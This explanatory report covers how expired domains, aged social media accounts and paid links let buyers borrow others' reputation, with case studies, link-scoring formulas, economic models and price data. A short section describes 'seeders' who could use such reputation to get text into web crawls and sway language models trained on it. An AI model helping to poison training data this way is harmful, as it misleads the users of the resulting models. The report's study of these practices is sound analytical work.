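# Expired Domains, Aged Accounts and Paid Links: What Borrowed Reputation Costs and What It Buys in AI Training Data

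## What it means to buy someone else's reputation online

The holder of a domain name, the address of a website, pays for it by the year, and if the payments stop, someone else can register it. Crystal Cathedral Ministries, an American church with a long-running television service, held the domain that carries its name from 1997 until the registration lapsed in 2022. The church did not explain the lapse in its later complaint. A search engine optimisation (SEO) agency then bought the domain at auction for $5,995. SEO agencies try to raise their customers' websites in search results, and this one advertised to online casinos. At first the domain showed what looked like a copy of the church's old website. The agency told the arbitrators that it sold links from the site to its customers. John Swinson, who decided the dispute for the World Intellectual Property Organization, found in *Crystal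 Cathedral Ministries v. Martina Zammit* (2023) that the purpose was to "unfairly use the reputation" of the church to raise the customers' search rankings, and ordered the agency to give up the domain.

The agency paid for borrowed reputation, which is standing that a site or account earned under one owner and that someone else pays to use. Small charities are a frequent source. Civil Society's *Some charities' websites used to promote gambling, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the web agency Digital Royalty checked 1,000 web addresses of charities that the Charity Commission had struck off its register in the past four years, and 52 of them promoted gambling. Councils, NHS services and universities had linked to such charities, and search engines treat those links as a sign of trust. Racing Post's *False addresses, fake reviews and media sabotage* names some of the organisations whose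 old addresses now promote casinos, including a Bristol group that helps women suffering domestic violence and a support service for unpaid carers in the Highlands.

Some of the 52 cases may not be purchases. Digital Royalty found that 41 of the addresses were registered anew after December 2022. The other 11 are harder to classify. Some may have been auctioned before the registry deleted the name, which normally leaves the original creation date in place, according to the security company Infoblox. Others may have been hacked.

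### Reputation and its signals

Economists usually treat reputation as a belief. In Hörner's model in *Reputation and Competition*, customers cannot see how hard a firm works. They start with a guess about whether the firm is good or inept, and revise it after each good or bad experience. The belief is about whoever runs the firm, and the firm earns it by what it does.

Strangers on the web rarely have that kind of experience to go on, so they and their software rely on signals such as the age of a domain, the number of other sites that link to it, or the number of followers an account has. Third parties keep these records under the name of the domain or account. The registry holds the creation date, the council's web page holds the link, and the social-media platform counts the followers. When the name passes to a new holder, the records stay where they are because the people who keep them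 don't have to do anything. The signals can therefore be sold, but the past conduct behind them can't. The agency did not hold the church's decades of services, and it did not acquire the people and habits that would make similar conduct likely in future.

Residual trust is the trust that people and software still give a name after its owner changes. It can persist even when everyone who created it wants it gone. In the forum post *Legacy kintera.org domain taken over by gambling site*, a user of charity fundraising software complains that old links to charities' giving pages now lead donors to a gambling site, apparently because the software company let the domain expire. The user's organisation had already asked its partners to update such links. Some of this trust wears off. Martin McGarry, an SEO consultant interviewed by iGB Affiliate, says that Google ranks a reused site highly only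 "for a short time", and describes a business that produces as many such sites as it can and uses them up.

The signals also differ in how well they survive a sale. When a registry deletes a domain and someone registers it again, the domain gets a new creation date, so its official age restarts, but it keeps its link history, meaning the links from other sites that still point to it.

### Two ways to score inbound links

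The crudest score is a count of the sites that link to a given site. Boldi and Vigna (2013) note in *Axioms for Centrality* that this count is easy to spam. Two more refined scores recur in discussions of web crawls. Both are computed on a network whose nodes are pages or whole sites and whose arrows are links.

PageRank, which Google's founders devised for their search engine, gives a node a high score if high-scoring nodes link to it:

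$$PR(x) = \frac{1-c}{n} + c\sum_{y \to x}\frac{PR(y)}{L(y)}$$

Here *n* is the number of nodes, the sum runs over every node *y* that links to *x*, and *L(y)* is the number of links leaving *y*. The constant *c*, usually about 0.85, is the probability that an imaginary reader follows a link instead of jumping to a random page. A node's PageRank is the share of time this reader would spend there in the long run. Each score depends on other scores, so a computer starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until they settle. Each node divides its score equally among its links, so a page with 100 units of score and 20 outgoing links adds 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 units to each page it links to.

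Harmonic centrality measures how near a site lies to all the others:

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

The distance *d(y,x)* is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. An older measure, closeness, is one divided by the sum of all distances. It breaks down on the web because many sites cannot reach many others, and a single infinite distance brings the score to zero. Boldi and Vigna's version, harmonic centrality, adds up the reciprocals of the distances instead, so a site with no path to *x* contributes nothing. Suppose a council, a hospital and a university link to a charity, and 40 more sites link to one of those three but not to the charity itself. If no other site can reach the charity, its harmonic centrality is 3 × 1 + 40 × ½ = 23. Unlike PageRank, harmonic centrality does not divide a site's influence among its links, so the council's link counts the same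 whether the council links to ten sites or ten thousand.

Neither formula includes a term for who owns the domain. If the charity closes and a casino registers the name, the score stays at 23 until somebody at the council, the hospital or the university edits a page.

### What changes hands

Three kinds of purchase let a buyer borrow someone else's reputation online. An expired domain is a domain name that someone else can acquire after its owner lets the registration lapse. An aged account is a social media account offered for sale on the strength of its age, followers or posting history. A paid link is one that a site adds to a new or existing article for money. The table compares these with a hacked site and the ordinary sale of a business.

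| | What the newcomer gets | Who is in control afterwards | The earlier owner's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domain | The name, with the links that still point to it | The buyer, while the fees continue | Often none; may not know of the sale |
| Aged account | The login, with the record attached to it | The buyer, subject to the platform | Hands over the login and leaves |
| Paid link | One endorsement | The owner who sold it | Stays, and lends the site's name |
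| Hacked site | Access without any right to it | The intruder, until the owner notices | Neither agrees nor receives payment |
| Sale of a business | The name along with staff, stock and obligations | The buyer | Sells, usually in the open |

Unlike an intruder, the buyer of an expired domain holds a valid registration. Nominet, the .uk registry, told Civil Society that re-registering expired domains is legitimate and common, and that it becomes concerned when new holders link once-reputable names to crime. Infoblox's list of buyers includes investors who hope to resell and security researchers who register dangerous names to keep them from malicious buyers. Borrowing reputation is therefore not wrongdoing in itself. The Crystal Cathedral agency lost its case because it set out to profit from the church's name and trademark, and the copied website counted against it.

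Visitors often cannot tell whether someone has bought a website's expired domain or hacked the site. In September 2026, a website that an NHS trust had created to review health apps for stroke patients began recommending offshore casinos. SBC News' *NHS health app's site becomes the latest to be cyber attacked* (2026) described this as a hack, while the trust said it was still establishing the domain's status. The owner of a hacked site can clean it and carry on, but a former owner whose registration has lapsed must buy the domain back or win a case to recover it.

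A buyer has less secure control over an aged account than over an expired domain, because no registry records the buyer as the new holder, the platform can close the account, and a seller who kept the recovery details might take it back. Someone who steals the password gets the same control as a buyer, and followers cannot see whether the original owner consented. By contrast, a company that takes over a whole business, including its account, also takes on the people who ran it, or at least the duty to answer its customers.

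When a site sells a link, its owner stays and the site otherwise runs as normal. A newspaper's readers, for example, still get the paper they trust, but it now contains one recommendation that the paper sold. A paid link is therefore the smallest of these purchases and perhaps the hardest to recognise, since a hacker can insert an identical link without paying. Two of the ten gambling cases that Digital Royalty found among 1,000 active charities were working websites with casino links inserted in their pages. The Racing Post found similar links on the homepages of The Rugby Paper and The Non League Paper. Their publisher said it had been unaware of the links and deleted them, but did not answer when asked how they had got there.

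One of these goods can also be used to supply another. The Crystal Cathedral agency bought a domain to sell links from it, so its customers would have been renting a reputation the agency had bought.

### From web page to training text

Casinos want visitors from search engines, but language models offer a different use for the same goods. A language model learns by predicting the next words in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and stores copies of what it finds. A large collection of these copies is a training crawl, and Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes one every month. Curators decide which crawled pages enter a training corpus. They extract the text, discard duplicates and pages they judge poor, and pass on the rest. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, cites a Mozilla Foundation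 report in which 64% of 47 language models had used at least one filtered version of Common Crawl, and puts Common Crawl's share of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at over 80%.

A seeder publishes text on the web to influence models later trained on it, perhaps so that they repeat a claim or describe a product or government favorably. Seeders don't need human readers, but a crawler has to fetch the page and a curator has to keep it. Borrowed reputation is worth the money to a seeder only to the extent that it makes those steps more likely. It might do so, since Burns, who works for Common Crawl, writes that Common Crawl uses both PageRank and harmonic centrality to guide its crawler.

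### Why old names are worth paying for

A seeder or a casino could register a new name for very little money. Friedman and Resnick (2001) explain in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* why a new name is also worth so little. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. Each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can look up the full record of any name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat who has changed names.

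When names are permanent, punishing whoever cheated in the last round is enough to keep nearly everyone cooperating. But a cheat who can get a new name for free can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick propose a convention called "paying your dues", in which newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them just often enough that no one gains by starting again under a new name. The average payoff per round is then 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players leaving each round, compared with 1 for full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average is about 0.95.

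The loss is small, but they prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. Established players must expect to do enough better than newcomers that they won't cheat and start over under a new name, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to let them take from newcomers. Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated gains almost nothing, because in a large population somebody cheats, if only by mistake, in nearly every round. On this account, distrusting newcomers is a reasonable response to names that are easy to replace, even though it is unfair to the honest ones.

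In Friedman and Resnick's model, players cannot sell their names. If they could, a newcomer could buy an established record instead of paying dues, and should be willing to spend up to what the dues would have cost. A cheat who ruined a name would lose the price of a replacement, so cheating would be profitable whenever it earned more than that. Friedman and Resnick found a related weakness in entry fees. In their example, a fee burdens wealthy players a hundredth as much as poor ones, so a fee high enough to keep the wealthy honest drives the poor away. They prefer an identifier that an intermediary issues only once to each person in a given community, without learning which identifier belongs to whom. A holder could presumably still sell it, but would be giving up the only one they could ever have in that community.

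*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which a firm's only asset is its name, and customers can see neither whether a firm is good or bad nor whether its name has changed owners. In this model, names are always traded, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. If only good firms bought them, customers would trust every good name and pay accordingly. A bad firm would then want to buy one too, because it could collect the same payments until its failures began to show. A follow-up, *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), found that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so the price responds to the conduct of the name's previous owner.

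Economists disagree about whether trade in names does harm overall. Owners who can sell their names when they retire have a reason to behave well until then, an effect Friedman and Resnick credit to another of Tadelis's papers. Filipovich (2000) modelled several economies with imperfectly informed buyers and found that trade in names did not improve outcomes and could worsen them. In Marvel and Ye's model in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (2008), high-quality owners are more likely to find a buyer when they retire, but the trade lowers what their reputations earn them before then. Friedman and Resnick observe that names in Tadelis's 1999 model pass from more skilled owners to less skilled ones, which reduces the information in a name without destroying it. A good name is still better evidence than no name, so observers keep relying on it and buyers keep paying for it.

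## How expired domains change hands and what they cost

Some domains come up for sale because their owners have closed down, and others because a renewal notice went to someone who had left the organisation. Infoblox lost one of its domains after missing a few emails. The new holder asked $40,000 for its return, the company declined, and the asking price is now over $52,000. Other organisations told Infoblox of demands above $100,000. These prices reflect what a domain is worth to the organisation that still depends on it. Other buyers usually pay far less, and the price depends partly on when they buy.

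### From lapse to deletion

A registry keeps the master list of names under one ending, as Verisign does for .com. Registrars such as GoDaddy sell registrations to the public and record them with the registry. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, sets the rules for generic top-level domains, endings such as .com, .org and .xyz that belong to no country. Countries make their own rules for endings such as .uk and .de, and some give a former owner little time to recover a name.

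Under most generic endings, a lapsed domain takes up to 80 days to reach the open market. Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues (2017), in *Game of Registrars*, describe the usual course:

| Stage | Usual length | Who can get the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-renew grace period | Up to 45 days | The owner, by renewing late, or the winner of an auction that the registrar holds |
| Redemption period | 30 days | Only the owner, for a higher fee |
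| Pending delete | 5 days | Nobody |
| After deletion | No limit | Whoever registers it first |

The grace period exists because registries automatically renew every expiring domain and then give the registrar 45 days to cancel before the fee is due. The registrar can therefore hold the domain free of charge during that time. It usually switches off the website or replaces it with a notice, which may be the first sign of trouble the owner sees. According to *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022), ICANN requires registrars to try to contact the owner twice before the expiry date and once in the five days after it.

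Many domains that reach deletion have hardly any history, and the old, well-linked ones that some buyers want are exceptions. In *Panning for gold.com*, Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues (2018) found that the most common age among 6.6 million deleted domains was 445 days, which is one year's registration plus the 80 days in the table.

### Auctions before deletion and the race after it

Buyers get their first chance at an expired domain while the registrar still holds it. Lauinger and colleagues report that in 2017 GoDaddy began charging a late fee on the 19th day after expiry and opened an auction on the 26th, when the owner could still renew. If the owner didn't, the winner paid the auction price plus the renewal fee, and GoDaddy recorded the winner as the new holder. The previous owner took no part in the sale and received none of the money. The old registration continues with its original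 creation date, so outsiders can't easily tell that the domain has a new owner. Registrars risk almost nothing on these auctions, since they can delete an unsold domain before they owe the registry anything.

Drop-catching means re-registering a domain as soon as the registry releases it. Verisign, the .com registry, tells registrars five days ahead which names it will delete. The deletions start at 2 pm Eastern Time each day and take about an hour. Customers of a drop-catch service place backorders, which are requests for names not yet released, and the service sends the registry many registration attempts around the expected moment of deletion. Unlike a registrar holding an auction, the service cannot promise to deliver the name. If it succeeds and several customers want the name, they bid against each other.

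Each accredited registrar can send only a limited number of requests, so drop-catch services collect accreditations. In February 2017, three of them held three quarters of all registrar accreditations. DropCatch alone had 1,252, each costing more than $4,000 a year. Lauinger and colleagues attribute at least 80% of all attempts to create a .com domain in August 2016 to failed drop-catching. Lauinger, Buyukkayhan and colleagues (2018) found in *From Deletion to Re-Registration in Zero Seconds* that 9.5% of deleted .com domains were re-registered in the same second they were deleted, and that older domains were especially likely to be re-registered immediately.

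Most domains stayed cheap despite this expensive race. An ordinary .com registration cost about $15 a year in 2017, and a drop-caught one cost $60 to $80. DropCatch caught an average of 2,773 .com domains a day, but on a typical day only 21 had rival backorders and went to auction. Most of these auctions stayed near the opening price. When Lauinger and colleagues checked them, about three and a half hours before closing, 3.9% had passed $1,000. Anyone can still register a domain that no service catches at the ordinary price.

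### How many domains get a second owner

In the first half of 2026, Infoblox counted an average of 50,400 re-registrations a day under generic endings, nearly 20% of new registrations there. The share was 24.5% for .com and close to 30% for .net and .xyz. The total was about 65,000 a day including the country endings for which Infoblox had data.

Infoblox calls all of these "dropcatch" domains, but it counts any name that existed before and reappears with a new creation date. That includes names that lay unclaimed for years, whose new holders may not know they had been registered before. The count leaves out domains auctioned before deletion, because their creation dates do not change. Lauinger and colleagues found a lower share with an older, narrower measure. In 2016, re-registrations on the day of deletion made up at most 9.5% of new .com domains.

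*Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026), which used Infoblox's own data, found a similar number of re-registrations but a very different share. It counted 1.5 million in 32 days of mid-2025, or about 47,000 a day, against 144.6 million new registrations, which would put the share near 1%. The 144.6 million can hardly be newly created domains in the ordinary sense, since only about 387 million domains existed worldwide at the end of 2025, according to *Global Domain Report 2026* (2026), the Dutch registry SIDN's summary of an industry survey. The 20% share is therefore easier to believe.

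Few of these domains become real websites again. Miramirkhani and colleagues followed 28 million deletions in 2017, and new holders caught about 10% of the domains. A month after being caught, 69% of those examined showed advertising or a parking page, a placeholder that often offers the name for sale. Another 18% returned errors, and fewer than 11% carried real content. Buyers favoured names with a history, as caught domains were 49 months old on average, against 32 months for the rest, and 10.8% had pages in the Internet Archive, against 3.2%.

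Harmful use is a small part of the total, though it is hard to measure. Infoblox's business customers looked up 66,000 of the 1.5 million domains in the 2025 study, and Muzammil and colleagues classed over 9,000 of those as malicious. Their malicious category includes gambling, which was the most common type. The 9,000 figure excludes domains that no customer looked up.

### What the buyer gets

The holder of a registration decides where the domain name leads. The sale does not include the old website, so a buyer who wants its pages has to rebuild them, as the Crystal Cathedral agency seems to have done. Links still lead to the name, as do other things that are less visible.

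Traffic can be almost free. In 2019, So and colleagues looked for expired domains that drop-catchers had passed over but that computers had looked up at least a million times before they expired. They registered 201 of them for $1,464.64, or about $7.29 each, and set up simple servers to record incoming requests. In four months the servers received over 650 million requests from 5.5 million internet addresses, and the traffic did not always decline over time. Many of the busiest domains had served machines more than people. One had been a torrent tracker, which helps file-sharing programs find each other, and another had collected figures on the use of university computer labs. Drop-catchers look for short names and popular websites, so they had no reason to want these domains. The domains matter a great deal for security, but requests from forgotten software are of little use to a buyer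 who wants readers or a respectable name.

Infoblox points out that the new holder can also receive email meant for the old one. Websites that load code from a domain keep loading it after a sale, regardless of who now supplies the code. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) cites an analytics service that closed in 2014. Criminals registered its lapsed domain and by 2022 were using it to steal card numbers from customers of more than 40 online shops whose pages still loaded code from it. In another case, large media websites kept requesting files from a startup's expired domain for years. Nobody noticed that the requests were failing until February 2026, when someone bought the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware.

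Allow-lists, which name the domains a system should accept, have the same weakness because they remain in force until somebody edits them. For example, a website can tell browsers to run scripts only from the domains on its list, but research cited by So and colleagues shows that attackers can get round this protection with an expired domain. Infoblox says some security products may also trust a domain more because it is old. Published datasets of web addresses can also still list a domain after its original owner no longer controls it.

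Whoever controls a domain such as example.com can also publish software under the matching heading, com.example, in Maven Central, a public library of Java components. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026) warn that a buyer could issue a harmful new version of a component that other programs fetch automatically. They found 214 headings with software published after the domain was re-registered, though this alone does not show whether the old or new holder published it, or whether it was harmful.

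Other things stay with the previous owner. A website proves its identity to browsers with a certificate and a matching secret key, and an owner who loses the domain keeps both until the certificate expires. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found about 7,300 certificates from earlier registrations that servers still presented after the domains were registered again. The Ethereum Name Service links names to cryptocurrency wallets, and one of its methods checks control of the domain only when the holder first makes the link. For 24% of the entries made that way, the domain's registration had since ended or changed, but the name still led to the old holder's wallet. It is uncertain whether a buyer also inherits the old site's standing in search results, since Google's 2024 policy against expired domain abuse is meant to prevent that.

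### When the history is bad

A buyer can also inherit a domain's bad reputation. Browsers and mail systems use blocklists to decide which domains to refuse. These lists identify domains by name, so a domain that a spammer once used can stay blocked after the sale.

Miramirkhani and colleagues found that buyers caught expired names on Google's list of unsafe sites about twice as often as other names. In a sample of roughly 145,000 caught domains, 3,893 had a malicious past, and 19.9% of these also counted as malicious after re-registration, compared with 1.2% of the others. Blocklists that are slow to remove names could account for some of that difference. But the 1.2% is about 1,700 domains, compared with about 775 that had a malicious past, so most of the domains that were malicious under a new owner had no known bad history.

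Some buyers want a domain because of its criminal past. Hackers often alter a website so that its pages fetch instructions from a domain the hackers control. If they let that domain expire, the pages keep contacting it. Infoblox's *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026) describes three operators who buy such domains and redirect the hacked sites' visitors to advertising, scams or malware. The operators seldom have to break into anything themselves. Infoblox has linked over 500 domains to one operator and over 700 to another. The practice is at least a decade old. *Domain-Z* (2016), by Lever, Walls and colleagues, examined six years of data for domains that had expired and then passed to malicious new holders. It identified 27,758 such domains on public blacklists and 238,279 that malware had looked up.

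### What most buyers pay

Dynadot's *Q2 2026 Domain Intelligence Report* (2026) covers more than 54,000 sales between April and June 2026 on the registrar's marketplace for second-hand domains. The median price was $18.87, within two cents of the year before, and 88.9% of sales closed below $50. These figures include both expired domains and domains that their owners put up for auction or offered at a fixed price.

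The number of links to a domain had almost no effect on its price. The median price of names with ten thousand inbound links was 5% above that of names with fifty, a gap of about a dollar. Age mattered just as little between one and twenty years, although names older than 21 years sold for about 1.3 times the market price. The name itself set the expensive domains apart. Among sales above $5,000, 57.5% had five characters or fewer, none contained a hyphen, and the median name was already taken under 26 other endings, compared with two in the market as a whole.

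These medians may hide some of the demand for links. The median was $18.87 for names of every length and also for names containing an AI keyword, so many sales must close at one standard price, presumably because nobody else bid. If a good link history started a bidding contest for one domain in twenty, the median would not change. The most expensive sales are a better test, and those domains had slightly fewer links than usual, with a median of 14 against 18. But only about 40 domains sold for more than $5,000, too few to show whether a small group of buyers pays for links.

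Ge, Dietze and Sattler (2025), who do not sell domains, found similarly low prices in *Analysis of Domain Name Sales and Auctions*. They collected daily listings for 32.4 million names on five marketplaces, mostly from 2024. About 73% of the names that sold probably went for less than $50, and 83% for less than $100. The recorded prices are minimums because daily snapshots miss the last bids. Most names do not sell. On GoDaddy, the largest of the five marketplaces, about 1% of the names on offer sold each month.

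Other marketplaces sell more expensive names. On Sedo, the median sale in 2025 was $800 and the average about $2,750, according to SIDN. The biggest sales there included gx.com, for $1.2 million, and pack.com, for $600,000. The value of such names is clear even without knowing anything about the websites that once used them.

### A buyer who pays for history

Infoblox's *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (2026) describes a buyer that spends unusually large sums, an operation the company calls Sable Squirrel. Sable Squirrel controls more than 10,000 domains, most of which support the illegal streaming of football matches with Vietnamese commentary. Advertisements on the pages direct viewers to betting sites that the same people appear to run.

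Sable Squirrel registers new domain names that resemble its own brands. These names are cheap and easy to replace when the authorities block them. It also buys expired domains at auction, which it seems to have started doing in June 2023. Their former owners include press outlets, charities, government campaigns, universities and well-known companies. Its purchases include healthymagination.com, once the address of a General Electric health programme, institutobancopalmas.org, which belonged to a Brazilian community bank, and veinteractive.com, which belonged to a British advertising technology company that collapsed in 2017. Thousands of other websites still send requests to veinteractive.com every day.

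The operation was using half of these domains within about five days of buying them, and 24% on the same day. Infoblox's explanation is that a domain bought for its reputation and visitors loses value while it is unused. About 12% of the purchases were in May 2026, just before the football World Cup.

In late 2025, computers infected with malware began contacting some of the domains for instructions, while visitors to the same addresses saw live football. Infoblox confirmed 405 such domains and found over 31,000 pieces of malware that connected to the operation's domains, many of which had its streaming brands in their file details. About 12% of the customer networks Infoblox monitors had looked up one of these domains since the change began.

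Vietnamese authorities froze the main sites of a piracy network called Xoi Lac TV in February 2026. In March they charged 30 people and seized about $12 million. Infoblox thinks this network is highly likely, but not certain, to be Sable Squirrel. New registrations nearly stopped for a month and had passed their earlier level by April.

The company could determine what Sable Squirrel had paid for about 160 of the expired domains. The total was more than $430,000, or roughly $2,700 each.

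| | Dynadot's marketplace, April to June 2026 | Sable Squirrel's priced purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Over 54,000 | About 160 |
| Price | Median $18.87 | Average about $2,700 |
| What was for sale | Expired names and names offered by their owners | Expired domains, many from known organisations |
| Where | Dynadot | Mostly GoDaddy, then DropCatch |
| Who published the figures | Dynadot, which sells domains | Infoblox, which sells security |

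### Why the prices are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from comparing a median with an average, which a few expensive sales can pull up. Dynadot gives no overall average in dollars, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Sales below $50 made up 88.9% of orders and 33.9% of the money spent. If those sales averaged about $19, the overall average was around $50. Sable Squirrel's average is still more than 50 times that.

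Much of the remaining difference comes from what buyers want. Most customers of a domain marketplace want a name for a new project or for resale, so they care about how it looks and sounds. Sable Squirrel would have had little use for healthymagination.com or institutobancopalmas.org as names for a football site, so whatever it paid was presumably for the reputation their former owners had built.

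Link counts are also a poor measure of that history, because they are easy to inflate. A marketplace that shows only the count ranks a small charity's domain with twenty links from councils and hospitals far below a domain with ten thousand links from one owner's worthless sites. Dynadot's 5% therefore shows that buyers pay little for the number of links, but not how much they pay for links from respected sites.

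The two sets of figures also come mostly from different marketplaces. Sable Squirrel bought most of its expired domains on GoDaddy and only occasionally used Dynadot, so Dynadot's data may underrepresent such sales. The winner of an auction usually pays just above the runner-up's limit, so Sable Squirrel's prices in the thousands imply that at least one other bidder was willing to pay nearly as much. That bidder may have been another gambling operation or an investor hoping to resell.

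The $2,700 may cover more than reputation. Thousands of websites automatically contact a domain such as veinteractive.com, which makes it valuable to someone who distributes malware. Buyers get links, visitors, age and technical connections in one purchase, and the average price does not show how much they paid for each.

Dynadot has a commercial interest in customers thinking domains are affordable, as Infoblox does in criminals looking rich and well organised. Ge and colleagues' data support the low prices. No outside figures confirm the $430,000, though Infoblox reached that total by pricing the domains one at a time.

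### Testing the $7 million estimate

From the 160 priced domains, Infoblox estimates that Sable Squirrel has spent more than $7 million on expired domains, but it does not say how many domains that covers. At the average price of $2,700, all 10,000 of the operation's domains would cost about $27 million, so the estimate must leave most of them out. At that price, $7 million would buy about 2,600 domains, roughly a quarter of the inventory. That is possible, since much of the rest consists of cheap lookalike names.

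The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the other 2,440 or so domains cost as much as the priced ones. The company's researchers may have found prices most easily for expensive sales, which are better documented and attract more attention, or started with domains whose former owners they recognised. A few very expensive purchases could also have raised the average. If the unpriced domains cost half as much on average, the total would be about $3.7 million. If they cost $100 each, which is more than most domains fetch at auction, it would be under $700,000.

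The $7 million estimate could be too low if Sable Squirrel bought some of its best domains privately, where no auction record exists. But a bias towards expensive names seems more likely, so the figure is better treated as a high estimate. The $430,000 for about 160 domains is much more certain, and it shows that at least one buyer has regularly paid more than a hundred times Dynadot's median price for previously used domains.

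## What aged accounts cost and what their age is worth

In 2022, more than 22,000 social media users discovered that they were following an account affiliated with Paraguay's ruling party, which none of them had chosen to do. The account had previously posted vaccination locations, and its former operators, who had links to the government, had allegedly sold it. *Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) reports that the owners took the account down within days, after users complained and the press covered it.

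This account came with followers, much as an expired domain comes with links. Other accounts for sale have no followers, and sellers often use the same words for different goods. A phone verification is the use of a number that can receive the code a platform texts to new users, and the buyer still has to create the account. A fresh account is a recently created login. An aged account, in the narrow sense, has existed for months or years and may have a posting history. An account with an audience has followers but may be quite new. DarkOwl's *Darknet economy of social media accounts* uses "aged" for accounts with ready-made followers, treating age and audience as one thing. A seeder may want only one of them. For example, posting in a forum that turns away new accounts requires an old account but not followers.

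### The price of a phone number

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* explains how researchers track what sellers charge for phone verifications on more than 500 websites and apps. They found 17 sellers, which rely on large collections of SIM cards and virtual phone numbers, and ranked them by web traffic. From the ten largest, they chose sellers that publish their prices and stock. A program now collects these figures daily for each platform and country, and the index weights each price by the number of verifications on offer. If one seller has 900 at 5 cents and another has 100 at 50 cents, the weighted average is 9.5 cents.

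In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) analysed a year of verification prices, up to July 2025. The average verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and photo ID rules apply, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives worldwide averages by platform of 10 cents for X and Instagram, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that stricter vetting may explain why verification costs more for messaging apps.

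Prices for Telegram and WhatsApp accounts also rise before elections. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, researchers found average increases of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but no such pattern for Facebook or Instagram. They attribute the difference to messaging apps showing a user's phone number, so a campaign needs local numbers to look local, whereas a Facebook account from anywhere can post about any country. At worldwide average prices, the increases come to 11 and 15 cents. The increases are consistent with the researchers' suspicion that influence campaigns are buying accounts, but the buyers can't be identified from prices alone.

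A cheap verification may not work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Many virtual numbers carry data that reveals their provider, and platforms now reject them. Without refunds, a 10-cent verification costs about 48 cents per working account at the lower success rate and 11 cents at the higher one.

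A ready-made fresh account has historically cost little more. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents. Twitter did not require a phone number at the time, and accounts cost more on platforms that did. Sellers asked between $0.45 and $1.50 for a Facebook account with a verified number, but only $0.10 for one without. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who paid people 10 cents each to create a YouTube account and hand it over. The client got 2,290 accounts for about $252. Software that looks for one creator behind many accounts would probably have missed them, because real people had made them separately.

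### What sellers ask for established accounts

For *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024), Beluri, Stivala and colleagues collected 38,253 listings from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The sellers asked for more than $64 million in total. The median asking price was $157, although the paper's conclusion gives it as $120.

| Platform | Phone verification, worldwide average | Account, median asking price | Median followers, where the seller stated them |
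|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 | $14 | 76,050 |
| X | $0.10 | $17 | 3,077 |
| Instagram | $0.10 | $298 | 26,998 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | $755 | 20,807 |
| YouTube | No separate figure | $759 | 25,700 |

Facebook and X accounts cost far less than $157 and accounts on the other three platforms cost far more, so that figure is not typical of any of the five. Only 40% of listings stated a follower count, so the follower counts and the prices don't describe the same set of accounts. Few sellers can have offered a Facebook account with 76,000 followers for $14. The cheap listings were probably plain accounts with little or no audience.

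The $64 million total is even less informative. Of that, $38 million came from 345 listings, each above $20,000, and one seller asked for $5 million. The totals for the five platforms also cannot add up to $64 million, since the largest, for TikTok, was $12.8 million and the smallest, for Facebook, was about $146,000.

All of these are asking prices, and overpriced accounts stay on the marketplace and in the data long after cheaper ones have sold. Cuevas and colleagues found some completed sales on one of the 11 marketplaces. Buyers paid an average of $731 in the 1,590 transactions with a public price, while the average asking price was $5,400.

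Even this comparison is rough. Cuevas and colleagues suspect that smaller and cheaper channels are overrepresented in public sales. The $5,400 presumably leaves out the most expensive listings, because sellers on that marketplace wanted $160.4 million for 4,641 YouTube channels, an average of about $34,600. The figures therefore don't show how much a typical seller lowers the price, but adding up asking prices clearly overstates what buyers spend.

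### How much of the price is for age

A fresh account costs cents and the median established account costs $157, but age seems to account for very little of the difference.

In the 2013 Twitter study, one seller charged 4 cents each for accounts with a median age of 323 days, while two others charged 1 to 3 cents for accounts less than a day old. Nearly a year of age therefore added at most 3 cents, and possibly less, because the sellers differed in other ways too. For example, accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of 4.7 cents across the study, compared with 3 cents for those without.

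Sellers could age accounts cheaply because they only had to wait. Thomas and colleagues found that sellers had held the accounts for a median of 31 days, and that Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed unused. But waiting can't give a new account a 2010 creation date, so very old accounts may cost more.

Most accounts on the newer marketplaces are fairly young. Beluri and colleagues found that over 70% of the accounts they could date were less than three and a half years old. Cuevas and colleagues tracked YouTube channels that changed identity after being put up for sale. The oldest video on these channels was 20 months old on average, compared with 11 years in a comparison group. Some of the channels may be older than they look, because owners can delete old videos, but a buyer who valued a long visible history would be unlikely to choose a channel without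 one.

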